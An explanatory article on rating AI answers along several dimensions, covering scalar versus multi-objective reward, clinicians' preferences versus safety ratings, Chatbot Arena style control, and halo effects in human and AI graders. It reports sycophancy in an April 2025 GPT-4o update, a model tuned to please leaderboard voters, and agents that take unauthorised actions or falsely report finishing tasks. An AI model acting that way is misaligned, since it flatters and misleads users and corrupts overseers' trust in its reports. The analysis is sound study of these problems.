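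A cautious developer can then rank responses by the bottom of each one's range. In another version of the model, this cut the preference for harmful responses from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing its 66.2% accuracy on ordinary requests. The bottom of the range is still a single number, but one rater's high rating offsets another's low one less easily than in an average.

### Answers that no weighted sum picks

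Some limits apply to weighted sums but not to single numbers in general. Suppose an assistant can give one of three explanations of a tax rule, each rated for correctness and clarity. The first is completely correct but incomprehensible (4, 0), the second is very clear but wrong (0, 4), and the third is middling on both (1.5, 1.5). A reader might well find only the third usable.

No weighted sum with non-negative weights ranks the middling explanation first, except when both weights are zero and all three tie. With weights *a* and *b*, the middling explanation scores 1.5 × (a + b). The other two score 4a and 4b, which average 2 × (a + b), so at least one of them scores that much or more. Changing the weights therefore only changes which of the lopsided explanations wins.

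Multiplying the ratings solves the problem, because the middling explanation gets 2.25 and the others get 0. Adding their square roots also works, giving about 2.45 for the middling explanation and 2 for the others. Both rules give less credit for extra points on a dimension that is already strong, and still output one number.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Researchers have also had this argument about artificial intelligence as a whole. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving to maximise reward, which they define as a single number (a scalar) that an agent receives at each step. They argue that a simple goal in a rich environment requires many skills. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger must recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead thieves. AlphaZero, a program rewarded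 only for winning or losing, learned openings, tactics and endgames in Go that earlier researchers had tried to specify one by one.

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk, and that human feedback can supply goals nobody knows how to write down. They regard learning with several separate objectives as a special case of maximising reward, and expect a solution to the general problem to cover it. Their proposal concerns the abilities that arise from pursuing any one such reward, which they distinguish from the claim that a reward can represent every goal.

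Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that intelligent agents usually have conflicting goals and should receive a separate reward for each. They reverse the argument about generality. A single reward is a list of rewards with one entry, so methods for lists are more general. They also point out that weighted sums can't reach some good compromises, as with the tax explanations, and that no scalar can represent strict priority.

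These mathematical points don't refute Silver and colleagues, because weighted sums are only one of their examples of what a scalar can represent, and a product is a scalar too. The claim about strict priority holds for continuous quantities but not for a finite set of ratings, as the base-5 formula shows.

Vamplew and colleagues' practical arguments are stronger. An agent that learns about each goal separately can adapt quickly when priorities change, while one that has seen only the total has little information to help it adapt. Separate rewards can also show which trade-off caused a bad decision, and can let an agent notice an unfamiliar trade-off and hand the decision to a person. On safety, they object to the other paper's example of an agent that is rewarded for collecting round pebbles and ends up building a corporation to do it. They think this example carries the same danger as the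 thought experiment about a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips.

They concede that a scalar reward is enough for learning, imitation and the basic development of language, and that an agent trained on one might develop separate internal goals, much as evolution gave animals hunger and thirst. They only doubt that this is the practical way to build such an agent. They also don't claim that separate rewards would make a superhuman system controllable. Their own design still needs a rule for choosing among the possible trade-offs, so someone has to decide how much each goal counts. However, people can make that decision after training and revise it when they see the results.

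The same advantage applies to judgements of an assistant's answers. A developer who kept the five ratings for the ibuprofen answers can decide next year that safety should count double and recalculate every score in the dataset. With only the overall ratings of 2 and 3, the developer would have to ask the raters again.

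## What overall preferences reward in practice

A rater who makes an overall choice doesn't record how much each dimension counted. If researchers also have separate ratings of the same answers on each dimension, they can estimate this by checking which ratings predict the choices. The estimates are rough because different weights can fit the same choices, but they still show how often people pick the safer or more accurate answer and what else influences their choices.

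### Clinicians' choices and safety ratings

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from MOOVE, a platform where clinicians judge AI models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers, without knowing which of 13 models had written them. The 9,236 prompts covered 76 specialties and ranged from short questions to detailed patient cases.

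The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to 2 on several criteria. A −2 means the answer is dangerous or seriously misleading, and a −1 means it has notable problems, such as leaving out an important constraint. The researchers count both as failures.

For 5,168 of the comparisons, the researchers had everything they needed to set a clinician's choice beside the same clinician's ratings. The table shows how the chosen answer's rating compared with the rejected one's:

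| Criterion | Chosen answer rated higher | Both rated the same | Chosen answer rated lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Handling of uncertainty | 54.7% | 41.3% | 4.0% |
| Clinical reasoning | 58.5% | 39.1% | 2.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness in 46.0% of pairs (the last two columns combined). In 19.8% of all votes, it was no better on any safety criterion. They conclude that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

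However, ties account for 42 of those 46 percentage points, and a clinician who finds two answers equally safe has to choose on other grounds. When the harmlessness ratings differed, the clinician chose the safer answer 93% of the time. The corresponding figure for accuracy was 97%. These percentages may be inflated by a halo effect, in which a clinician who likes an answer also rates it as safer, and the comparisons behind them make up only about a fifth of the total. Still, the percentages are hard to reconcile with the idea that clinicians often knowingly pick the more dangerous answer.

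The ties do reveal a different weakness of recorded choices, which look the same whether two answers tie at 2 or at −2. If two assistants told a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen, a clinician would still have to pick one, and the better-written answer would be recorded as a win. A count of wins therefore doesn't show how often the winning answer was dangerous.

### Safety ratings and surface features

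Elhassan and colleagues then tested how well different features of the answers predicted the choices. They sorted the features into three groups and fitted a separate logistic regression to each, using the differences between the two answers. To measure the fit, they used McFadden's pseudo-R²:

R² = 1 − (log-likelihood of the fitted model / log-likelihood of a model with no features)

A value of 0 means the features predict no better than a coin toss, and 1 means they predict every choice with certainty. The last column shows each value as the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the regression gave to the clinician's actual choice.

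| Features | Pseudo-R² | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 75% |
| Refusal and escalation | 0.0002 | 50% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 83% |

The researchers call the second group "surface" features and report that it accounts for 51.6% of the explained preference, compared with 48.3% for safety. Those shares are each group's R² divided by the sum of all three, which assumes that the groups explain separate parts of the choices. Safety and surface features mostly explain the same part, because their separate R² values of 0.551 and 0.588 add up to far more than the combined R² of 0.731. Adding surface features to the safety ratings raises R² by 0.180, and adding safety ratings to the surface features raises it by about 0.143. So each group adds some information, but safer answers also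 tended to be clearer and more complete.

Calling completeness "surface" is also questionable, because an answer about ibuprofen that never mentions bleeding is incomplete and therefore unsafe. Clinicians rated clarity and completeness themselves, and both are reasonable to want in medical advice. The result is better evidence that clinicians care about several things at once than that they value style over safety. Length is harder to defend as a criterion, but the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones.

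The pattern was similar across specialties. In the six groups with enough data to report separately, the surface features' share ranged from 54.1% in internal medicine to 66.4% in urology. Refusal and escalation were rare, so the near-zero result for them can't show how clinicians would react to an assistant that often refused.

### Popular models and failure rates

Small effects on individual choices could still add up to a misleading ranking of models. Elhassan and colleagues ranked models by Bradley–Terry score and compared the scores with how often each model failed on harmlessness. The most popular model, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, had the highest failure rate of the 12 models listed, at 18.0%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked second but failed 7.2% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B ranked second to last but failed 6.8% of the time.

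One chart in the paper plots popularity against the harmlessness failure rate and gives a correlation of −0.61. If higher numbers on the popularity scale mean more popular models, then popular models failed less often, which would contradict the paper's conclusion. If the scale is a rank, with 1 for the most popular, then popular models failed more often. The second reading fits the caption better, but neither fits the paper's own results, where the correlation between preference score and failure rate across the 12 listed models is about −0.06. Using ranks doesn't make it much stronger. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5.

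The models also faced different cases. Specialists chose models that suited their work, so models that could read images got more of the difficult image-based questions. On cardiology questions about ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. The five models with reported ECG results failed on accuracy between 26.3% and 42.0% of the time overall, while none of the other seven failed more than 18.4%.

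Hard cases raise a model's failure rate but don't necessarily lower its preference score, because the model it is compared with answers the same question. A model could therefore have both a high preference score and a high failure rate even if clinicians always chose the safer answer. Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge that the mix of cases limits comparisons between models, and the votes on individual pairs are stronger evidence.

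To make the ranking safer, the researchers reversed every vote in which the clinician had rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several models changed rank. The rule does not address pairs in which both answers are equally dangerous, and it can reverse a vote for an answer that is slightly less harmless but much more accurate.

Clinicians' feedback may still help improve a model during training, even when it is too coarse to certify the model as safe. CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, reports that a model aligned in its own MOOVE project improved on its base version in 11 dimensions, including safety.

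### Factual errors and confident writing

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) used two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group rated answers from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. The other marked whether each answer contained any of ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. Because the groups were separate, a rater's general impression couldn't influence both sets of judgements, as it could in the MOOVE data. However, members of the public may miss errors that a clinician would catch.

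The researchers used 900 texts, written by four models or taken from human references. The tasks were summarising news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. They then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score:

overall score ≈ baseline − (weight₁ × error₁ + weight₂ × error₂ + … + weight₁₀ × error₁₀)

The team coded each error as 1 if present and 0 if absent, then used Lasso regression, which shrinks the weights and sets the weakest ones to zero. Refusal had the largest weight. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's request had much smaller weights. Four kinds of error, including harmful content, had zero weight, probably because each appeared in under 1% of the texts. The experiment therefore can't show how much people object to harm.

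A low weight for factual errors could mean that raters noticed them and didn't mind, or that they didn't notice them. A second experiment points to the latter. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to write either cautiously and uncertainly, or authoritatively and persuasively. Crowdworkers again marked errors, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which each group found a factual error:

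| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the confident answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers knew what they were testing and checked only 300 answers for each kind of error, spread over five sets of instructions, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the difference is large. The crowdworkers reported more than half as many errors as the researchers in the cautious answers and only about a tenth as many in the confident ones. This suggests that raters could miss the error in the warfarin example, where Answer A gives its false assurance with complete confidence.

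Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68). Assertiveness may raise scores, or good answers may simply sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 13B, which was trained with reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than a model from Cohere at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that such training increases confidence more than quality. The two models differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

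The group that checked for errors also gave overall scores, which tracked the errors more closely than the other group's did. Looking for mistakes first seems to make people give them more weight, although some raters may only have wanted to be consistent. HelpSteer2-Preference's annotators also rated attributes first, so their choices probably give correctness more weight than quick votes would.

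Estimates like these also assume that raters have settled views to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often form a preference only when asked for one, especially on questions of value. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing annotators also changes whose values the data reflect, so unstable opinions may not explain all of these changes. Either way, weights estimated from one group of raters may not hold for another.

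### Length and formatting on Chatbot Arena

Public leaderboards have far more votes than these studies but usually no separate ratings. However, a program can count some features of an answer without a rater. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) used such counts to estimate how much style affects votes on Chatbot Arena.

To the usual Bradley–Terry formula, the team added four differences in style, covering length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

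P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

β_A and β_B are the models' scores. Each z measures one difference in style, and each γ measures how much that difference matters to voters. For length, the calculation starts with:

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The team then normalised each measure to make their effects comparable.

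The regression can separate length from the models' scores because the same two models are compared many times and the gap in length varies. If model A wins more often when its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. If A's answers were always longer by the same proportion, the regression could not separate A's quality from its length using only votes between those two models.

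Length had a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, one extra unit of length on the normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%, while one extra unit of lists raises it only to 51%. When the team left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, because answers with more lists tend to be longer.

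These effects are modest for a single vote but can reorder models with similar scores. With all four controls, the top model stayed first, but GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, Grok-2 mini fell from 6th to 18th, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The method can't separate a preference for length from a preference for something that comes with it. A worked explanation of a maths problem makes an answer longer and more likely to be right. If voters prefer the answer because it is right, the regression may still attribute their preference to length, and the adjusted ranking then penalises a model for explaining its work. Qualities that nobody measures, such as charm or false confidence, cause the opposite problem because their effect stays in the model's score. LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational and hoped to run randomised trials. Showing voters the same content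 with different formatting, for example, would isolate the effect of formatting.

Style control also applies an average correction without checking facts. It would discount Answer A's length in a vote against Answer B, but it couldn't detect that A's advice was dangerous.

Arena later added emojis and tone to its analysis, using an AI model to classify each response's tone from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses won 64% of votes against neutral ones. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, with 54%, possibly because some users ask to be insulted for fun. Friendly answers may be better in other ways too, so these win rates don't measure the effect of tone alone.

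An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that dropped after this correction. Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised this version to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers can evidently tune a model to what voters like, and a leaderboard based on votes gives them a reason to do so.

According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found in August 2025 that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, so it went back to uncorrected scores for search. In May 2026, it added corrections for two other biases it had found in some newer votes, including a preference for the answer on the left. Arena has also begun to measure some things without relying on votes alone, and in October 2026 it launched an index of how often AI agents take unauthorised actions or falsely report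 that they have finished a task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If people reward agreeable answers, an assistant trained on their reactions may become more agreeable than is good for them. OpenAI faced this problem on 25 April 2025, when it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

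OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

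A new signal can have this effect even if the old one stays the same. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on users' thumbs-up/down ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings are added to the primary score with a weight of 0.2, the honest answer has the higher total, 0.88 to 0.78. With a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used.

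OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not blame the thumbs data alone. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but several together may have contributed to the sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so broadly. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

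Overall preferences also influenced the decision to release the update. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

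The episode suggests that users' approval is an unreliable measure of quality, but it doesn't show that using separate signals is enough to prevent the problem. OpenAI was already combining several signals and still got the balance wrong. After the rollback, the company said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when users liked the new model.

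## Whether human raters tell the dimensions apart

Rating a response on several scales is useful only if the scores measure different things. Sceptics suspect that raters form one overall impression of a response and give it roughly the same score on every scale. If they are right, a developer who pays for five ratings learns little more than one would have shown, and a formula that gives extra weight to the correctness scores mostly rewards general appeal.

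The same doubt hangs over the MOOVE data, where clinicians may have marked up the accuracy of answers they liked for other reasons.

### Correlations in the HelpSteer labels

HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 report the correlation between helpfulness and each of the other four scales. A correlation of 1 means that two ratings rise and fall together in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.

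| Correlation with helpfulness | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues also used regression to predict helpfulness from the other four ratings, and they present the result as a comprehensive picture of what makes a response helpful. The four ratings together explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, but correctness alone explains 72.7% (the square of its correlation with helpfulness). Coherence, complexity and verbosity therefore add only 0.3 percentage points between them. Each rating's contribution was statistically significant, but with 37,120 responses even a tiny contribution would be.

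The published figures also limit how often the helpfulness and correctness scores can differ:

average squared gap = SD_h² + SD_c² − 2r × SD_h × SD_c + (mean_h − mean_c)²

In HelpSteer, the average squared gap between a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings is 0.29, calculated using the standard deviations of the two ratings and their correlation. Ratings are whole numbers, so two different scores have a squared gap of at least 1. At most 29% of responses can therefore have different scores, and at least 71% have identical ones. In HelpSteer2, the average squared gap is 0.19, so at least 81% of responses have identical scores.

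The rise in correlation between the two scales from one dataset to the next may have causes other than a stronger halo effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that nearly all the newer responses were coherent, with an average of 3.64 out of 4, so factual accuracy mattered more to how helpful they seemed. The newer responses also varied more in correctness, and a wider range usually raises a correlation. If correctness had predicted helpfulness as closely as before, the wider range alone would have raised the correlation from 0.85 to about 0.90. Finally, HelpSteer2's labels combine three annotators' ratings, which cancels out some of the random error that lowers correlations.

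In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) used HelpSteer2 labels to test AI graders and cited the 0.94 as a limitation. They think the correctness labels partly reflect something other than correctness. A grader that judged only the facts could then disagree with the labels and still be right.

The sceptic's case is weaker for complexity and verbosity, because annotators clearly didn't copy their helpfulness scores onto those scales. But neither scale has a good or bad end, so a favorable impression wouldn't obviously raise or lower the score. A correlation near 0 also doesn't rule out a relationship. If annotators disliked both very short and very long answers, verbosity would affect helpfulness without producing a linear trend.

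### Agreement on each scale

If annotators judge a dimension reliably, two of them should give the same response similar scores. Wang and colleagues measured this for HelpSteer2 with quadratic weighted kappa:

kappa = 1 − (average squared disagreement / average squared disagreement expected by chance)

Squaring means that a disagreement of 4 points counts 16 times as much as a disagreement of 1. The team reports kappa at three stages:

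| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After final filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

Between the first two stages, the team clarified the guidelines, for example on whether coherence covers earlier turns of a conversation. It also removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest and kept only the three closest ratings, so the clearer guidelines account for only part of the improvement.

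Coherence has one of the lowest kappas even after filtering, but annotators may not have disagreed much about it. Most responses scored close to 4, so annotators would often have agreed by chance. The coherence ratings vary too little to show much about which responses are clearer than others.

The final filter removed samples with too much disagreement about helpfulness, and kappa for helpfulness rose by 0.085. Kappa for correctness rose by almost as much, 0.078, although the filter did not use correctness ratings. Kappa for complexity and verbosity rose by only about 0.01 each. Annotators who disagreed about helpfulness evidently tended to disagree about correctness too, while their disagreements about complexity and verbosity were largely unrelated.

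In the original HelpSteer, one annotator scored each response, and the correctness and helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.85. When two annotators scored the correctness of the same response at the start of HelpSteer2, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.47. The comparison is rough because the datasets and measures differ, but it suggests that an annotator's correctness score was more closely related to the same person's helpfulness score than to another annotator's correctness score.

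A halo effect would produce this pattern, but so would an honest mistake. An annotator who misses a false claim has good reason to rate the response as both correct and helpful, while one who spots the claim has good reason to lower both ratings.

### Real connections and halo effects

A wrong answer is usually unhelpful, so even a perfect rater's scores for correctness and helpfulness would be correlated. HelpSteer's definitions strengthen the correlation, because correctness includes completeness and helpfulness is a rating of overall quality. Psychologists call the real correlation between two qualities "true halo" and the correlation that raters add "illusory halo".

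Suppose two raters score the same five answers. One checks the facts and then judges how well each answer meets the request, while the other is swayed by tone.

| Answer | First rater: correctness | First rater: helpfulness | Second rater: correctness | Second rater: helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and complete, dry | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Accurate but covers half the question, curt | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
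| One small slip, pleasant | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Serious error, very friendly | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Wrong throughout, brusque | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both raters used the same five pairs of scores, so the correlation between correctness and helpfulness is 0.87 for each. The first rater's scores are accurate, while the second's would train a reward model to score a friendly answer with a serious error as entirely correct. A developer needs to check the facts independently to identify the second rater.

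The correlation between ratings is also an unreliable measure of how closely the qualities themselves are connected. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?* (1988), participants rated sets of videotapes that varied widely in how strongly the qualities shown were actually correlated. This variation had only a small effect on the correlations between the participants' ratings, and only extreme differences between the sets had a reliable effect. The 0.94 correlation between correctness and helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 is therefore not a firm estimate of how closely the two are connected in the responses themselves.

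### Thorndike's aviation cadets

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920). He had noticed in a 1915 study that ratings of the same man for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were closely correlated. He then examined ratings of aviation cadets by army officers, who were supposed to rate each quality separately.

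In one officer's ratings of 137 cadets, intelligence correlated 0.51 with physique, 0.58 with leadership and 0.64 with character. Thorndike considered such figures "too high and too even". Intelligence might well help someone lead, but it should have much less to do with physique. The effect was weaker among three other raters, whose ratings of physique correlated on average 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character.

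Thorndike found the same error in ratings of aviation officers' technical flying ability. He regarded flying as a specialised skill and estimated that its correlation with general ability as an officer could hardly exceed 0.40 among the cadets.

The effect was stronger for some raters than others, which supports Thorndike's explanation, since the qualities of cadets in general shouldn't depend much on who rates them. But he relied on his own estimate of how closely the qualities should be connected. It is reasonable to expect a much closer connection between correctness and helpfulness than between intelligence and physique, so the same argument is harder to make about HelpSteer.

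### Causes of halo and its effect on accuracy

Later psychologists proposed three ways in which a halo effect can arise. Kim, in *Effects of rating criteria order on the halo effect in L2 writing* (2020), a study of essays in a second language, summarises them:

- A general impression colors every score. Asking for an overall rating alongside the separate ones may make this worse, and HelpSteer's helpfulness scale is such a rating.
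- One conspicuous quality influences the others. A rude answer might lose points for correctness, for example.
- The rater can't distinguish between two qualities, perhaps because the instructions define them poorly.

William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, defined the halo effect as "putatively inflated correlations" between ratings and recommended better scales as one way to reduce it. There was only weak evidence for the expected link between more halo and less accuracy, which Cooper described as a "halo-accuracy paradox". A 1989 meta-analysis, which Kim also cites, again found only a weak relationship between the two.

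The paradox is easier to understand if the qualities really are connected. Suppose a rater can't check the facts in an answer about tax law. If careful, complete answers are usually correct too, a rater who guesses correctness from the overall impression will be right more often than one who scores at random. The guess fails for the unusual answer that is careful, complete and wrong. A separate correctness scale is most useful for catching those answers.

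The harm from halo also depends on how the scores are used. Kim notes that halo may not matter when the aim is to rank essays by overall quality, but it spoils feedback on a writer's particular strengths and weaknesses. Likewise, a developer can tolerate some halo when the scores only need to show which of two answers is better, but not when the aim is to reward correctness without also rewarding charm.

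*Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993), a critical review, questioned whether halo is common, inflates correlations or does harm. Because nobody had found a satisfactory way to separate true from illusory halo, the review proposed that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes. A lower correlation between scales is therefore not enough to show that a new rating form or training course has improved the ratings.

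### A form with the same number of levels on every scale

Sometimes the scoring form makes raters' scores look too similar across criteria. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a writing test in Western Australia. Each year, about 200 trained raters marked stories by some 87,000 schoolchildren. The raters first gave an overall judgement, then scored eight criteria, including vocabulary, spelling and subject matter. Seven of the nine scales ran from 0 to 7, so the rubric formed a nearly regular grid.

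The total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for a child who gets 1, 2 or 3 on every criterion. About 55% of the children got the same score on at least seven of the nine criteria. The same children's reading and mathematics results showed no such clusters, and the age groups' average scores did not explain them.

Humphry and Heldsinger first suspected that raters' overall judgement was influencing their other scores. They tested this with 27 raters and 632 stories, giving each rater only one criterion, so that nine people contributed to each child's total. The pattern remained, and they concluded that a general impression was not its main cause. The test doesn't fully rule out a general impression, because a rater who scores only vocabulary can still be influenced by liking the plot, and all nine raters might like the same story.

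Next, they looked at overlaps in the wording of the scoring descriptions. A story earned a 2 for form if it had a beginning and a complication, and a 2 for organisation if it had two or more connected ideas, so a story that met the first description almost automatically met the second. In a trial with 20 raters and 300 stories, removing such overlaps reduced the pattern only modestly.

Finally, a team compared about 100 sample stories and gave each criterion only as many levels as it could distinguish. Vocabulary got seven levels and paragraphing got three. When raters used the new rubric on about 72,000 stories, the clusters disappeared. They had appeared in each of the five years before the change and didn't return in the three years after it.

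The timing is good evidence that the rubric caused the clusters. But the new rubric also changed some criteria, for instance by splitting punctuation in two, so the number of levels may not account for the whole improvement. Unequal scales also break up clusters even if raters still work from one impression, because they can no longer give the same number on every criterion when some scales stop at 2 and others go up to 6. The smoother totals therefore don't prove that raters had started to judge each criterion separately.

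In a separate study, scores from the new rubric correlated at 0.921 with a scale built from pairwise comparisons of the same writing. This supports the total score but is little evidence about the individual criteria. The reliability index fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.94. Humphry and Heldsinger point out that the halo effect inflates reliability, because scores that repeat one another look consistent.

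HelpSteer's form is also a grid, with five levels on each of its five scales. But the low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that its annotators did not simply give the same score on every scale, so the Australian results may apply mainly to helpfulness, correctness and coherence.

### The order of the scales

Kim tested whether the order of the criteria affects how similar the scores are. Kim chose 30 essays about smoking in restaurants, written by Asian learners of English, that seemed uneven in quality, for example with good vocabulary but poor organisation. Four experienced teachers scored them from 1 to 7 on content, organisation, vocabulary and language use. Each teacher scored one criterion for the whole set, then waited at least a week before starting the next. The correlations between their scores on different criteria ranged from 0.23 to 0.61.

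Twelve newly trained raters scored the same essays three times, and Kim excluded one whose ratings were erratic. The criteria appeared on the screen one at a time, in the usual order, in reverse or at random, and raters couldn't go back to change a score. Correlations between their scores on different criteria ranged from 0.60 to 0.90, so essays that looked uneven to the teachers looked much more uniform to these raters. The most strongly correlated pairs were content and organisation, and vocabulary and language use.

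| Order of criteria | Average correlation between criteria | Average variance of an essay's four scores |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Reverse | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Random | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Kim concluded that random order slightly reduced the halo effect, perhaps because it sometimes separated similar criteria. A statistical model that adjusted for each rater's severity supported this, as raters distinguished the difficulty of the four criteria more clearly under random order. But the last column of the table suggests the opposite, because a strong halo effect should make an essay's four scores more alike, and they varied most in the usual order. With 11 raters and such small differences, the benefit of random order is uncertain. Two raters showed signs of halo in all three orders.

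The gap between the teachers and the new raters is much larger than the differences between the orders. This may be because the teachers scored one criterion at a time, with a week in between, but they also had at least three years' experience teaching writing. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

### Training, extra raters and separate checks

Warning raters about halo can reduce it without making their ratings more accurate. In *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), 123 college students, some of them trained, each used one of five formats to rate videotaped job performances. Training significantly reduced halo, though unevenly across the two jobs on the tapes, but it did not improve accuracy. Raters who know that similar scores look suspicious can spread their scores out without observing more closely. The format affected both halo and accuracy,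 but no single format worked best for both jobs.

Adding raters helps with some kinds of halo. If one annotator dislikes a response for personal reasons and marks it down on every scale, averaging in two other annotators' scores can dilute the effect. But averaging won't remove an impression that all three share, such as the trust that Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers seem to have placed in confident writing.

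For a response to a warfarin patient, the better remedy is to have someone who can check the facts, such as a pharmacist, score correctness while other annotators score tone and clarity. A friendly answer might still sway the pharmacist, but they would have independent knowledge to judge it against. This costs more than having one annotator fill in every scale, so it makes most sense where an error could do serious harm.

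A developer can also test for halo directly by changing one quality at a time. One group of annotators could score a clear, accurate response while another scores a copy that differs only in one wrong figure. The correctness score should fall, and the helpfulness score probably should too. If the coherence score also falls, even though the wrong figure contradicts nothing else in the response, the annotators' opinion of the response's accuracy has affected their rating of its coherence.

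## Whether AI graders score the dimensions separately

Changing one figure in an answer and collecting new scores is slow and expensive with paid annotators. An AI grader can rescore thousands of altered answers in a day. Researchers can therefore look for halo effects on a scale that would be impractical with people. They use three tests:

- The correlation test measures how closely the scores on different dimensions rise and fall together.
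- The prediction test measures how well the dimension scores reproduce the grader's overall verdict.
- The damage test makes an answer worse in one respect and checks whether only the matching score falls.

Any of these tests can mislead by itself. The table shows the results for four imaginary graders:

| Grader | Correlation between scores | Verdict predictable from the scores | Effect of adding a false claim |
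|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each dimension, then averages | As high as the answers warrant | Yes | Correctness falls |
| Checks each dimension, but weighs them differently for each request | As high as the answers warrant | Only partly | Correctness falls |
| Copies one general impression into every box | Very high | Yes | Every score falls |
| Copies its score for tone into every box | Very high | Yes | No score falls |

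Careful scoring and copying can both produce a predictable verdict, while a sensible change of weights can make the verdict unpredictable. The damage test is the best of the three, as long as researchers check that the score for the damaged dimension falls and the other scores don't change.

### Five criteria on Arena-Hard Auto

In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) ran the first two tests on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user prompts. Four AI graders compared other models' answers with those of a reference model, usually an early GPT-4. Each grader judged every pair on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, choosing one of five labels for each criterion, from "A much better" to "B much better". Its instructions were not to mix the criteria. In the same reply, it then had to consider how much each criterion should count for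 that request and give an overall verdict.

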